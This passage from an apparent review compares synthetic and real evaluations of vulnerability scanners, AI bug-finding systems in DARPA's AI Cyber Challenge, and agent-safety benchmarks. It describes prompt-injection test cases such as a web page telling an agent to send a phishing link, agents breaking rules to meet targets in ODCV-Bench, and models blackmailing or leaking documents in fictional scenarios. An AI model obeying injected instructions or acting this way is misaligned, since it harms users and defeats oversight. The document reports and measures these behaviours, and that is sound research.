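The same tool finds half of the vulnerabilities or a fifth of them, depending on the counting rule. The rule rarely makes this much difference for written test cases, because each flaw has one label and usually one location. A comparison of Juliet and CVE scores should therefore account for how strictly detections were counted for each.

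Even under the stricter rules, a scanner can get credit for a warning that gives little help. CVE-2017-5130 is a flaw in the XML library libxml2. The calculation of a text's length can overflow, so the program reserves too little memory and then copies the text into it. None of the six analysers flagged the calculation, but Flawfinder and CodeQL flagged the copying instruction. Lipp and colleagues accept this as correct because the damage occurs there. However, Flawfinder searches for risky functions by name, so it would have flagged the same instruction even if the length had been right.

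Lipp and colleagues compare their results with those of earlier synthetic tests, but ran none themselves. Infer, an analyser from Meta, had found an average of 79% of Juliet's flaws in four categories. On the real vulnerabilities, it was among the three analysers that found the fewest. Flawfinder found more vulnerabilities than Infer under all four rules while flagging about as many functions.

Another earlier study, on 118 Juliet flaws, found that the analyser Cppcheck outperformed Flawfinder. Lipp and colleagues found the opposite order on real vulnerabilities. The use of planted flaws may not be the reason, because the order also differs between studies of real vulnerabilities. In a different study of real vulnerabilities, Cppcheck found 83.5% and Flawfinder 36.2%. That study counted a vulnerability as found if the analyser flagged any part of the affected file, which may explain why its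 order differs from that of Lipp and colleagues.

Scanners can also fail on real programs for reasons that small test cases do not cover. CodeQL produced no results for Binutils after several attempts over more than two weeks, so Lipp and colleagues counted it as detecting none of that package's 59 vulnerabilities. Its low total is partly due to this incomplete analysis, which better rules for recognising flaws would not necessarily fix.

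False alarms create a separate problem, even for a tool that performs equally well on written and real code. On Juliet's C and C++ cases, tool C in the earlier experiment flagged 59% of the flawed functions and 7% of the sound ones. Since Juliet has 21,265 flawed functions and 39,213 sound ones in that set, about 82% of the flagged functions were really flawed. In the programs that Lipp and colleagues used, the known vulnerabilities affect 223 of 55,203 functions, or 0.4%. With the same two rates, the share of flagged functions that contained a known vulnerability would be

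0.59 × 0.004 / (0.59 × 0.004 + 0.07 × 0.996) ≈ 0.03.

The share of correct warnings would fall from four in five to about one in 30, purely because real programs contain so much more sound code. The true share would be somewhat higher because real programs also have flaws that nobody has reported. Goseva-Popstojanova and Perhinschi cite a study of one commercial tool on three health-record systems, in which between 2% and 26% of the warnings were correct.

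### Android scanners and the case for simple tests

A test with planted flaws should predict real performance well if those flaws look the same to the tool as real ones. In *A Comprehensive Study on Static Application Security Testing (SAST) Tools for Android*, for example, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2024) ran 11 scanners on two synthetic suites and on 250 CVEs from 229 Android apps, and found no significant difference between the synthetic and real results. One scanner, AUSERA, found about 90% of the flaws of the types it supports, both in GHERA, one of the synthetic suites, and among the CVEs.

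Zhu and colleagues attribute the similarity to pattern matching. Many Android flaws are a single unsafe setting or function call, such as a request to encrypt data in a mode known to be weak. The request looks much the same in a ten-line example as in a banking app, and a scanner can recognise it without following data through the program. The path-traversal flaws in the Java study, by contrast, involve file-opening calls that can be safe or unsafe depending on what happened to the path beforehand.

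Compiling an app can change even a simple pattern in its source code. APKHunt, another of the scanners, searches for the permission name MODE_WORLD_WRITEABLE to detect files that any app may alter. In source code reconstructed from a compiled app, that name can appear as the number 2, so the search finds nothing.

The agreement is also weaker for some scanners than for AUSERA. Zhu and colleagues made a second version of the CVE set with at most three examples of each flaw type, which shows how much the mix of flaws matters.

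| Scanner | Flaws found in GHERA | Among the CVEs | Among the CVEs, at most three per type |
|---|---|---|---|
| APKHunt | 85.7% | 94.9% | 87.9% |
| SUPER | 33.3% | 52.3% | 38.9% |
| QARK | 30.8% | 68.1% | 40.0% |

All three scanners did better on the CVEs than on the synthetic suite, the reverse of the usual gap. The full set contains about 30 examples each of several vulnerability types that the scanners detect well, and most of the difference disappears when no type is allowed to dominate the set.

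Those numbers understate how unevenly real Android flaws are spread across types. The team labelled roughly 2,100 flaws, of which 1,449 were failures to check a server's identity, and sampled those failures down to keep the benchmark manageable. A scanner that was good at finding only such failures could still do well on an unweighted sample of published Android vulnerabilities.

The researchers built the CVE set only from types of flaw that at least one of the scanners supports. The CVEs they labelled included another 34 types that none of the scanners supports, and they judged that 27 of these would be hard to detect without understanding what the app is meant to do. Synthetic and real results therefore agree for types of flaw the scanners support, but this is little evidence about other types.

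Zhu and colleagues also warn against using the scores to compare scanners, because each scanner's score covers a different set of flaws. In the second synthetic suite, JAADAS found every flaw of the types it supported, but it supported only 14% of the types. A scanner that supported all the types and found 80% of the flaws would rank lower despite being far more useful. The study is good evidence that tests on planted flaws can give accurate detection rates for simple patterns, but weak evidence on whether such tests rank scanners correctly.

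### Detectors that learn from the test cases

With ordinary scanners, a person has to write a rule that fits the template, but a machine-learning detector can learn the template from labelled examples. *ROMEO* (Brust, Sonnekalb and Gruner, 2021) describes several detectors that reached 96% to 97% accuracy on parts of Juliet. It also explains how a model can score highly without learning anything about security.

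The most obvious clue is in the function names, since a model can learn to associate "bad" with flawed code. In some types of case, the presence of supporting functions also distinguishes the flawed version from the main correct one. Brust and colleagues therefore replaced the names of functions defined in each case with random codes, and removed the main correct function and any supporting code that would reveal the answer. Their finished data set covers 91 types of weakness.

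If near-identical copies of an example appear in both the training and the test data, a model can also answer from memory. Brust and colleagues cite an earlier project in which 90.2% of the Juliet examples were duplicates after the researchers reduced the code to a small vocabulary. In Brust and colleagues' own version, which keeps more detail and includes the related functions, only 2.6% were duplicates. They add that the REVEAL study, by Chakraborty and colleagues, criticised Juliet for having far more duplicates than real-world data sets.

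Removing exact duplicates still leaves variants built from the same template. Brust and colleagues assigned examples to training and test sets at random, so a model may train on one variant of an integer overflow and be tested on another. A stricter split would keep all variants of a template in the same set. Accuracy also needs a baseline, because about 74% of the training examples in ROMEO are sound, and a model that labeled every example "sound" would be right that often.

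These leaks matter even more for language models, which read names and comments as ordinary text. The original Juliet code marks its flaws with comments that begin "FLAW", as in the test case Esposito and colleagues print, so an unaltered file gives the model the answer. Removing the comments and names helps, unless the model memorised the public suite during training.

Training on real code avoids the templates but often introduces wrong labels, which distort scores in a different way. Juliet's labels are almost always right because its authors wrote each flaw deliberately, but somebody has to decide which functions from public repositories are flawed. Brust and colleagues describe a project that left this decision to three static analysers, including Cppcheck and Flawfinder. They point out that a model trained on such labels can learn the analysers' rules and will then make similar errors.

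Wrong labels can also reverse a ranking. Suppose 100 of 1,000 real functions are flawed, and the analyser that supplies the labels flags 100 functions, only 30 of which are flawed. A detector that copied the analyser would match every label and score 100%, though it would find only 30% of the flaws. A perfect detector would flag all 100 flawed functions but score 30%, because only 30 of them are labelled as flawed.

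If a detector's score falls when it moves from Juliet to code from real projects, the cause may be unfamiliar code, wrong labels or both. Researchers can separate the two by having people check the labels on a sample of the real code. If the detector still does badly on the checked sample, wrong labels cannot be the whole explanation.

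## AI bug-finding systems on planted and unplanted bugs: DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

The comparisons of scanners on written test cases and on CVEs used different programs for each, so differences in the code could explain part of any difference in a tool's scores. The AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC) largely removed that problem, as NIST's SATE VI trial had done for static analysers. The US defence research agency DARPA and its health counterpart ARPA-H ran the contest from 2023 to 2025. They had bugs planted in real open-source programs and let autonomous AI systems search the code. The systems found planted bugs and also some bugs in the same programs that nobody had planted.

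The competitors were "cyber reasoning systems", which find a bug, prove that it exists and write a patch without human help. All seven finalists combined fuzzing with language models, but in different proportions. The system from 42-b3yond-6ug relied on fuzzers and used models mainly to write starting inputs for them. FuzzingBrain, entered by the team All You Need Is a Fuzzing Brain, ran ordinary fuzzers in parallel and used 23 strategies built on language models for the rest of its bug-finding.

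### The August 2025 final

*SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) analyses the final using the contest's database, the finalists' code and discussions with organisers and teams. Its authors include a leading member of the winning team and staff of Kudu Dynamics, which helped run the contest.

The systems ran for about 143 hours, each with $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 of language-model credits. The scored part had 48 challenges made from 24 projects, ranging from a 16,000-line image library to Wireshark, which has 4.9 million lines. Systems had to search the whole program in 16 challenges and only a recent change to it in the other 32. To prove a bug, a system had to submit an input that triggered it through a fuzzing harness, a small program that feeds input to one part of a project. A proof earned two points at the start of a challenge and one at the deadline, while a patch earned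 three to six.

The organisers listed 63 vulnerabilities in advance, 40 in C and 23 in Java. People wrote most of them by hand, modelled on old bugs but not copied from them, so that language models could not have memorised them. A few were natural bugs that the organisers found during preparation or took from unreported OSS-Fuzz findings, so the planted set is not purely synthetic. Some challenges had no planted bug and were included only for finding unknown ones. Zhang and colleagues count eight of these in their text, but their list of challenges has 12.

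### What the planted bugs were like

The handwritten bugs don't all lie along the path of one sample input, as LAVA's do, and many look realistic. Triggering one required a valid spreadsheet file, and triggering others required an input that would still work after URL decoding or decompression. But some planted bugs resembled puzzles. According to Zhang and colleagues, three were backdoors marked with the word "flag", a convention from hacking competitions, and a system could repair them by deleting the marked code. Two bugs in curl, a program for transferring data, required inputs that passed through cryptographic or similar calculations, and no system found either. Another five repeated one mistake at different places in a single function.

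The recent-change challenges were also artificial in the length of their changes. Changes with a planted bug ran from 163 to 1,407 lines, while those without one ran from about 3,200 to more than a million. A system could have told the two groups apart by length alone. Even a system that didn't do this had far less code to search when the bug was planted.

Zhang and colleagues also ran plain parallel fuzzing as a baseline, and it found 34 of the 63 bugs without any language model. The contest systems found 22 of the 29 bugs that the baseline missed, and 15 of those 22 were in recent-change challenges. Language models evidently helped with bugs that fuzzers alone could not trigger, particularly when a recent code change indicated roughly where to look.

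Plain fuzzing could find more than half of the 63 planted bugs without AI, so a system's score over all of them depends a good deal on how reliably it runs an ordinary fuzzer. The organisers meant some of the planted bugs to test patching, and a system must find a bug before it can show how well it repairs one. Plain fuzzing would probably find a smaller share of the natural bugs in the same programs, because OSS-Fuzz had already exposed many of the easy ones.

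### Eighteen, 25 or 27 unplanted bugs

DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the systems together found 54 of the 63 planted bugs (86%) and patched 43. An earlier version of the announcement gave the number of planted bugs as 70. If the count of 54 and the results of the fuzzing baseline are both right, the systems missed two of the 34 bugs that plain fuzzing could find. Zhang and colleagues attribute such misses mostly to mundane failures, such as running out of disk space or checking only once for a crash that appeared only on the second run.

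Published totals for the unplanted bugs differ. DARPA counted 18, six in C and 12 in Java. Zhang and colleagues list 25 across ten projects, ten in C and 15 in Java, and report that every team found at least one. Woeste writes in *Hack to the Future* that engineers reproduced all 27 candidate issues. She works for the Open Source Technology Improvement Fund, which handled the reports to the projects after the contest.

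None of these sources explains the differences, but timing and definitions probably account for most of them. DARPA published its figure in the week of the final, before the engineers had finished reproducing the crashes. There is also no fixed rule for what counts as one bug. Thirteen of the 25 bugs on the longer list are in two Java programs for reading documents, PDFBox and POI, and most of the Java bugs involve a program running out of memory or nesting function calls too deeply. Several such crashes may share a cause, so two people may count different numbers of bugs from the same crashes.

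A reproducible crash also may not be a security flaw. Woeste notes that POI's developers tell users to expect any kind of exception when the library processes a document, so they don't treat exceptions as vulnerabilities. Other bugs fell outside a project's threat model, the attacks its developers commit to defending against. OSS-Fuzz had already found one of the bugs, and the projects had fixed several before the reports arrived.

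DARPA's and Zhang and colleagues' counts allow a comparison of patching rates, but not of finding rates. The systems patched 43 of the 54 planted bugs they found (80%). They patched 12 of the 25 unplanted bugs on Zhang and colleagues' longer list (48%), or 11 of 18 by DARPA's count (61%). According to DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*, all 11 of those patches were for Java bugs, and the systems patched none of the six C bugs. Planted bugs may be easier to repair because a person wrote each one as a deliberate, limited change to working code. Differences in programs and bug types could also explain the gap, and its size is uncertain because there were so few unplanted bugs.

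The systems found 86% of the planted bugs, but no equivalent rate can be calculated for unplanted bugs because their total number is unknown. The challenges without planted bugs help little in estimating it. They produced only two of the 25 finds, one each in two healthcare and monitoring programs. The other ten produced none, which could mean that the code had no bugs or that the systems missed them.

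Planted bugs may even have stopped systems from finding natural ones. One PDFBox harness had six planted bugs that made the program hang or run out of memory. Once a system triggered the easiest one, repeated timeouts kept it from exploring the code beyond that bug, which contained two more planted bugs, according to Zhang and colleagues. Any natural bug in that code would have been equally hard to reach.

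### Seven teams and no second ranking

If each team had separate scores for planted and unplanted bugs, the contest would show whether the two rankings agree. The table gives the points each team earned for proofs, before penalties. The number of accepted proofs can be calculated from the submission counts and accuracy rates that Zhang and colleagues report.

| Team | Points for proofs | Accepted proofs | Final score |
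|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 79.6 | 43 | 392.8 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 70.1 | 41 | 105.0 |
| Theori | 54.3 | 34 | 210.7 |
| Trail of Bits | 52.4 | 28 | 219.4 |
| FuzzingBrain | 52.3 | 28 | 153.7 |
| Shellphish | 47.8 | 28 | 135.9 |
| Lacrosse | 1.5 | 1 | 9.6 |

The final score is a poor measure of bug-finding because most of the points came from patches and correctly matched reports. Ranking the seven teams by their points for proving bugs, instead of by final score, reverses the order of five of the 21 pairs (Kendall's τ = 0.52). 42-b3yond-6ug came second at proving bugs but sixth overall, partly because it lost most of its patch points to a fault in its submission code.

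Even the proof points include credit for unplanted bugs. FuzzingBrain reports 28 vulnerabilities in the final, six of them previously unknown. The other 22 could have earned at most 44 points, at two points each, but the team scored 52.3, so at least 8.3 points must have come from unplanted bugs. Correlating these scores with counts of unknown bugs would overstate the relationship, because the same finds would count in both.

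A fair comparison would subtract each team's unknown bugs from its accepted proofs, but the counts of unknown bugs are not stable enough to rank the teams. In August 2025, Team Atlanta claimed six, three in C and three in Java, including a SQLite bug from the semifinal a year earlier. Zhang and colleagues later credited it with ten. On their count, Team Atlanta leads FuzzingBrain ten to six, the same order as for planted bugs. On the teams' own counts, they tie at six, and without the SQLite bug FuzzingBrain leads six to five. Since the order of these two teams depends on who counted and when, a τ for all seven teams would be arbitrary.

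The Java results are weak evidence that teams rank differently on planted and unplanted bugs. Theori earned the most points for Java proofs, with 31.6 to FuzzingBrain's 29.7 and Team Atlanta's 27.0, but FuzzingBrain won the organisers' award for proving the most unplanted Java bugs. However, FuzzingBrain's margin over the other teams is unclear, and Team Atlanta's system had failed without warning on every POI challenge, where four of the 15 unknown Java bugs were found.

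### What else the scores measured

Similar failures affected most of the teams. Zhang and colleagues conclude that stability accounts for most of the gap in scores. Trail of Bits and Theori were competitive early but nearly stopped scoring after the third and fourth of the contest's seven phases. The most likely trigger was a Wireshark challenge whose compiled files needed about a terabyte of disk space. Lacrosse's central scheduler ran out of memory and never recovered.

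A crash can raise or lower the agreement between teams' rankings on planted and unplanted bugs. A system that crashes at the start finds neither kind, which makes the rankings agree more for reasons unrelated to skill. If Lacrosse came last on both and the other six teams' rankings were unrelated, Lacrosse alone would supply six concordant pairs out of 21, and τ would average 6/21, or 0.29. A late crash makes the rankings agree less, because all the unplanted bugs on the longer list came from challenges in the second and third phases, while the planted ones continued into the seventh. Teams that dropped out halfway missed planted bugs but, as far as anyone knows, no unplanted ones.

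Ranking the teams by how much they spent on language models gives the final ranking with only one pair of teams swapped (τ = 0.90), a much closer match than between proof points and final score. Team Atlanta spent $29,400 on models and 42-b3yond-6ug spent $1,100. More model use may have produced better results, but spending also depends on stability, because a system that has crashed stops using models.

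The scoring rules shaped behaviour as well. Because points fell with time and duplicates cost nothing in accuracy, every team submitted each new proof as soon as it could. Wrong submissions reduced a team's score on a challenge by a multiplier, which Team Atlanta gives as

multiplier = 1 − (1 − a)⁴,

where a is the share of submissions that were correct. At a = 0.5 the multiplier is 0.94, so a team could be wrong half the time and lose only 6%. Theori chose a more aggressive strategy than most and even submitted patches for bugs it had not proved. Only 62% of its proofs and 32% of its patches were correct. The penalty came to 16.3 points and dropped it from second place to third.

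Maintainers of real projects would weigh wrong submissions differently from the contest. Chin, Kim and colleagues (2026) report in *OSS-CRS* that curl closed its bug bounty, a scheme that pays for reports of security flaws, after AI-written submissions overwhelmed its reviewers. For a volunteer who must check each report, a system that is wrong half the time may be worth much less than 94% of one that is always right. The contest's formula rewards exploration, as its designers intended, so maintainers might rank the same systems differently.

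### Finds after the contest

All seven teams published their code, and several have since used their systems on software with no planted bugs. Woeste gives totals for three of these teams.

| Team | Accepted proofs in the final | Vulnerabilities found since |
|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 43 | 25 in 16 projects |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 41 | 12 in and around the Linux kernel, 10 elsewhere |
| FuzzingBrain | 28 | 62 in 26 projects |

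These finds are good evidence that ability in the contest carries over, at least broadly, to ordinary software. Maintainers had confirmed 43 of FuzzingBrain's 62 vulnerabilities (69%) and 17 of Team Atlanta's 25 (68%). Systems that had only learned the patterns typical of the contest's bug-writers would not have produced these results.

The order is another matter. FuzzingBrain moves from last of the three to first, so two of the three pairs reverse and τ is −0.33. But the totals depend on effort as much as skill. Roughly,

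new bugs found = programs searched × bugs per program × share of those bugs found.

Finding new vulnerabilities shows that a system works on natural bugs, but we can't rank systems by how many they find unless they search the same code with the same resources. If each program has two discoverable bugs, a system that finds 5% of the bugs in 1,000 programs reports 100, while one that finds half the bugs in ten programs reports ten. The teams searched different software for different lengths of time, with systems they had kept changing since the final.

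Such an experiment was hardly possible with the systems as released. Chin and colleagues examined all seven and found that each relied on cloud services the organisers had since shut down. Team Atlanta's system needed more than 20 virtual machines and 42 tebibytes of storage. The parts of each system also depended on each other so heavily that nobody could test one team's fuzzer with another team's patcher, or work out which technique had earned which points.

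Their framework, OSS-CRS, removes much of this obstacle. A user lists the systems to run in one configuration file and gives each a fixed set of processor cores, a memory limit and a dollar budget for language models. The framework then builds the target program, runs the systems in separate containers and blocks any model request that would exceed the budget. It works with any of the more than 1,000 projects in OSS-Fuzz. Chin and colleagues moved the winning system onto it and found ten previously unknown bugs in eight projects, three of them high-severity.

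They ran only one system, so their results can't be used to rank systems. But a researcher could now give several systems the same budget and the same current programs, first with planted bugs and then without. The researcher could then count the unplanted bugs each system found, removing duplicates by hand as Böhme and colleagues did for fuzzers. This would provide the second ranking that the contest lacks, but it still wouldn't provide a miss rate.

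### Benchmarks made from past vulnerabilities

Other tests of AI bug-finding use old natural bugs instead of new planted ones. CyberGym, for example, contains 1,507 past vulnerabilities from 188 projects. In its main task, an agent receives a description of a vulnerability and the program's code, and must produce an input that triggers the vulnerability.

CyberGym's task differs from discovery because the agent gets a description of the kind of flaw to look for and often its location. That resembles AIxCC's recent-change challenges, in which the systems did best on bugs that plain fuzzing had missed. A model that is good at building inputs but poor at noticing suspicious code could score well on CyberGym and still find few bugs without a description. CyberGym's bugs are also old, so models may have memorised them, a risk that AIxCC's organisers avoided by writing their own bugs.

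Work on CyberGym also led to the discovery of 34 previously unknown vulnerabilities, at a time when the best combination of agent and model reproduced only about 20% of the known ones. A system with a low benchmark score can therefore still find new bugs, since it can search many programs. But the total of 34 doesn't show whether the models that reproduced more known bugs also found more new ones. Testing that would require a count for each model, with equal budgets and the same programs. Until such counts exist for more than a handful of models, a CyberGym ranking is evidence of how well models reproduce known bugs, and using it to predict how well they find new ones is only a plausible guess.

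### A capability, not yet a risk

AIxCC and CyberGym measure what a system can do when its operator asks it to look for bugs. Risk also depends on who asks, what they do with the result, and how soon somebody repairs the flaw. An input that lets a maintainer reproduce a crash also gives an attacker a place to start. In AIxCC it was often only a start, because the contest called for inputs that made a program misbehave. In its predecessor, the Cyber Grand Challenge (2014 to 2016), by contrast, competitors crafted attacks on each other's software. Turning a crash into control of a machine takes further work, which neither the planted nor the unplanted count includes.

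Defenders may gain more than attackers from a given improvement in bug-finding if they use it first and can keep up with repairs. DARPA put the average cost of a successful task in the final at about $152, far below many bug bounties, and attackers would benefit from such low costs too. The affected projects had fixed 36 of FuzzingBrain's 62 later finds by the time Woeste wrote. The other 26 were either unconfirmed or still awaiting a fix, and the danger until they are fixed depends on whether someone else has found the same bug.

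## Agent-safety benchmarks compared on the same models

The systems in the AI Cyber Challenge searched other people's software for planted flaws, whereas an agent-safety benchmark tests the agent itself. It plants a harmful request, a hidden instruction or a temptation and measures how often the agent gives in. These results cannot yet be compared with natural failures. Li and colleagues, who sorted 40 agent-safety benchmarks by the source of pressure on the agent, report that the field has not checked benchmark results against incident data from real deployments.

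Researchers can still run the same models through several benchmarks and compare the rankings. If two benchmarks rank a pair of models in opposite orders, they can't both be ranking overall risk correctly. Each may still be accurate for the kind of failure it tests, since a model that refuses to help a fraudster may be easy to hijack. Matching rankings would prove less, because both benchmarks may share a bias or reflect something else, such as general capability. These comparisons can therefore show that one score doesn't represent agent safety as a whole, but they can't show that any score predicts natural failures.

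### What the five benchmarks plant

In AgentHarm, the user openly asks the agent to do something harmful, such as commit fraud. Li and colleagues count 110 basic tasks, or 440 with variations, and 104 simulated tools. Each task requires two to eight of these tools. A language model grades the agent's work against criteria that people wrote for the task, and the usual score is the average share of criteria met, with lower scores being safer.

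InjecAgent and AgentDojo both test prompt injection. In InjecAgent, the model receives an ordinary user request and then a prewritten tool result that contains an attacker's instruction. A simple rule checks whether the model calls the attacker's tool. In each of the 1,054 cases, the attacker wants either to cause direct harm or to steal data. The model never has to plan a task or find the poisoned data for itself. Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024) designed AgentDojo to remove this limitation.

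In AgentDojo, an agent carries out the user's whole task in a simulated office, chat service, travel agency or bank. For example, the user may ask it to invite Dora to Slack, using the email address on her website, while the attacker wants it to send a phishing link to a colleague, Alice. The attacker can put the instruction on a web page the agent has to read. After the run, a function written for that attack checks the simulated accounts to see whether the link was sent. AgentDojo also records whether the agent finished the user's task. Debenedetti and colleagues paired every user task with every attacker's goal in the same setting, which gives 629 cases (40 × 6 + 21 × 5 + 20 × 7 + 16 × 9). The current version has more than 900, according to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026).

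In R-Judge, the model reads about 570 records of what other agents did and labels each one safe or unsafe. The model takes no actions itself, so the benchmark tests whether it recognises danger, not whether it avoids danger when it has tools.

ODCV-Bench (the Outcome-Driven Constraint Violation Benchmark) has no attacker either. The agent works at a command line in one of 40 professional scenarios and has a performance target that it can reach more easily by breaking a rule. In one version of each scenario the agent is instructed to meet the target, and in the other it is only under pressure to do so. Four AI judges rate the severity of the agent's actions, which count as misaligned if the median rating is 3 or more. Two of the benchmark's creators also worked on the comparison by Li and colleagues.

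### Realism and the level of the score

Of the 40 benchmarks in the catalogue, 34 run in a sandbox, where the agent calls simulated or restricted tools. Four run real tools inside containers, one uses live websites, and one, ToolEmu, uses a language model to generate the tools' replies. Li and colleagues conclude that more realistic environments consistently produce higher rates of unsafe behaviour. Their main example is OpenAgentSafety, a containerised benchmark in which agents behaved unsafely in 50 to 86% of the vulnerable tasks even when the user asked for nothing harmful. In ToolEmu, the safest agent failed 23.9% of the time.

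These two benchmarks differ in their tasks and models as well as their realism, and one figure describes the best agent in its study while the other is a range. To isolate the effect of realism, a researcher would have to run the same models on the same tasks at two levels of realism, as NIST did for static analysers when it put injected bugs and existing ones in the same programs. Emulation can also overstate risk. When people reviewed the failures ToolEmu had flagged, they judged that 31.2% were not real risks.

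The labels are approximate. Li and colleagues class AgentDojo as containerised, although its inbox and bank accounts are data objects in a Python program. Toy environments may plausibly hide dangerous behaviour, and given the results for fuzzers and scanners, it would not be surprising if the rate of such behaviour differed between sandbox and workplace. But the catalogue doesn't measure that difference and contains no evidence on whether realism changes how the models rank.

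### Twelve models on four benchmarks

Li and colleagues also tested 12 models on four of the benchmarks. The figures below are the published rates of unsafe behaviour, so higher is less safe. Llama 4 Maverick has no AgentHarm score because of limits on access to the model.

| Model | AgentHarm | AgentDojo | InjecAgent | ODCV-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 4% | 100% | 0% | 24% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 4% | 50% | 0% | 36% |
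| Claude Opus 4.6 | 6% | 100% | 0% | 12% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6% | 100% | 0% | 45% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 6% | 55% | 0% | 33% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 10% | 50% | 0% | 39% |
| Minimax M2.7 | 12% | 89% | 0% | 35% |
| GLM-5.1 | 12% | 97% | 0% | 25% |
| Qwen 3.5 35B | 16% | 76% | 0% | 36% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 20% | 97% | 0% | 30% |
| Grok 4.20 | 74% | 40% | 2% | 67% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | – | 92% | 42% | 16% |

Li and colleagues report a Kendall's W of 0.10 (p = 0.94) for the four benchmarks' rankings of the 11 models with complete results. W would average 0.25 for four unrelated rankings, so these four appear to agree slightly less than random ones would. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 are among the safest models on AgentHarm but have the worst possible score on AgentDojo. Grok 4.20 is the least safe on AgentHarm and ODCV-Bench but the safest on AgentDojo.

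Two of the four benchmarks hardly separate the models. On InjecAgent, no attacks succeeded against ten of the 11 models, and Grok comes last because one attack in 50 succeeded. On AgentHarm, the same ten models score between 4% and 20%, or two to ten cases out of 50, so one or two cases can move a model several places in the ranking. GPT-5.4 graded the AgentHarm runs, including its own.

### Is the AgentDojo column upside down?

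The reversals depend mostly on the AgentDojo column, and there are good reasons to suspect that its values are inverted. Li and colleagues calculated the attack success rate as one minus a "security" score, which is correct if security means that the agent resisted. But Debenedetti and colleagues explain that the original benchmark's "security function" checks whether the attacker's goal has been met. Invariant Labs, which helped develop AgentDojo, also describes the security measure as whether an attacker can achieve their goal. On that definition, one minus security is the share of attacks that failed.

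Li and colleagues ran AgentDojo through Inspect, a framework for testing models, apparently using the version in Inspect's public collection of benchmarks. The documentation for that version, Inspect Evals' *AgentDojo*, is ambiguous because it defines security as whether the agent avoided the attacker's goal, then adds "targeted attack success rate" in brackets, which measures the opposite.

Other published scores suggest that the scores in the table above are reversed. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (Sakib, Haque and colleagues, 2026) reports tests on AgentDojo's four original settings with the attacker's instruction in a tool's output. None of the 403 attacks on GPT-5.4 succeeded, whereas the table gives a success rate of 100%. For GPT-OSS-20B, the paper reports an average success rate of about 42%. The table has 55%, which would become 45% if reversed. The paper's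 attacks came through an extra tool that the attacker controlled, so the numbers need not match exactly, but a difference in set-up is unlikely to turn 0% into 100%. In a competition run by Gray Swan, people attacked 13 models and succeeded in only 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5, the predecessor of Opus 4.6.

A rate of 100% would also be surprising in itself. An agent can score 0% by ignoring every injection, but to score 100% it must obey every injected instruction and carry each one out correctly. Some of the original attacks take up to 20 steps. One of the travel attacks required booking an expensive hotel and emailing the user's personal data to the attacker, and GPT-4o never completed it.

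Anticipating doubts about the 100% scores, Li and colleagues argue that very capable agents follow all instructions, including injected ones. They also point out that the models rank similarly across AgentDojo's four main settings (τ between 0.76 and 0.92). That check cannot detect whether the scores are reversed in every setting, because each pair of models would change order in all of them and the agreement between settings would stay the same.

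The effect on W is easy to calculate from the table. Because so many models tie, the formula needs a correction. With m benchmarks, n models and t models in each tied group,

W = 12S / (m²(n³ − n) − mΣ(t³ − t)),

where S, as before, measures how far the models' rank totals spread around their mean. Here m = 4 and n = 11, and the ties reduce the denominator from 21,120 to 16,848.

| AgentDojo column | S | W | Approximate p |
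|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 267 | 0.19 | 0.67 |
| Reversed | 784 | 0.56 | 0.01 |

The first value differs from the published 0.10, perhaps because Li and colleagues handled ties differently. Neither of these figures shows detectable agreement. The second value would reverse the conclusion, because the benchmarks would then agree more than chance would explain. Likewise, the strongest correlation Li and colleagues found between any two benchmarks, a τ of −0.53 between AgentDojo and ODCV-Bench, would become +0.53.

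The reversal is likely but not confirmed, and comparing the scorer's code with the released results would settle it. Even a confirmed reversal would be weak evidence that the benchmarks agree, because the agreement would depend heavily on Grok coming last on all four. Without Grok, and without InjecAgent, which can't separate the other ten models, W for the three remaining benchmarks would be 0.48. Three unrelated rankings average 0.33 and would reach 0.48 or more by chance about 17% of the time. The study therefore can't show whether agent-safety rankings are related.

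### Eighteen models in three orders

Wang and colleagues provide better evidence. They ran the official code of R-Judge, InjecAgent, AgentHarm and AgentDojo on up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025. Only five models have AgentDojo results, so the comparison excludes that benchmark and is unaffected by any confusion over its scoring. Eighteen models have results for the other three. For R-Judge, the ranking below uses specificity, the share of safe records that a model correctly labeled safe.

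| Model | AgentHarm rank | InjecAgent rank | R-Judge rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1 | 17 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 2 | 11 | 15 |
| o3-mini | 4 | 6 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 13 | 1 | 6 |
| Mistral Large | Joint last | 9 | 14 |

W is 0.37 for the published scores of all 18 models, barely above the 0.33 expected from three unrelated rankings. It is 0.33 when specificity is replaced with balanced accuracy (the average of a model's accuracy on safe and on unsafe records). A developer who chose a model by one of these benchmarks would learn almost nothing about its rank on the other two.

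Noise in the test items is not the reason. Wang and colleagues applied the random-halves method, which gave an estimated agreement of 0.54 for FuzzBench's bug rankings, and got at least 0.96 for each of these three benchmarks. The benchmarks measure something stable, but not the same thing. (The team ran each model only once per benchmark, so variation between runs could still matter.)

R-Judge tests how well a model judges safety risks, InjecAgent tests whether it resists attacks by a third party, and AgentHarm tests what it will do for a malicious user. Wang and colleagues expected the rankings to differ for that reason, and the disagreement doesn't make any of the three benchmarks invalid. Their result counts against buyers treating a single score as a measure of a model's overall safety.

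### Correlations from seven models

Wang and colleagues saw a trade-off between R-Judge and AgentHarm among seven models, but it disappeared among 18. If scores on two benchmarks are unrelated, Spearman's ρ across n independent models varies around zero with a standard deviation of 1/√(n − 1), which is 0.41 for seven models and 0.24 for 18. Chance alone produces a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction about 27% of the time with seven models and about 4% with 18. Chance is therefore enough to explain the early trade-off.

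Two other early correlations also shrank as more models were tested. The correlation between R-Judge specificity and a test of general knowledge was 0.85 for the first nine models and 0.16 for 20. In another comparison, more capable models seemed more willing to blackmail people or leak documents in fictional scenarios. That correlation went from −0.44 in 21 models to −0.16 in 40, although this change could be due to chance. Researchers tend to follow up striking correlations, which in a small set of models are usually partly due to chance.

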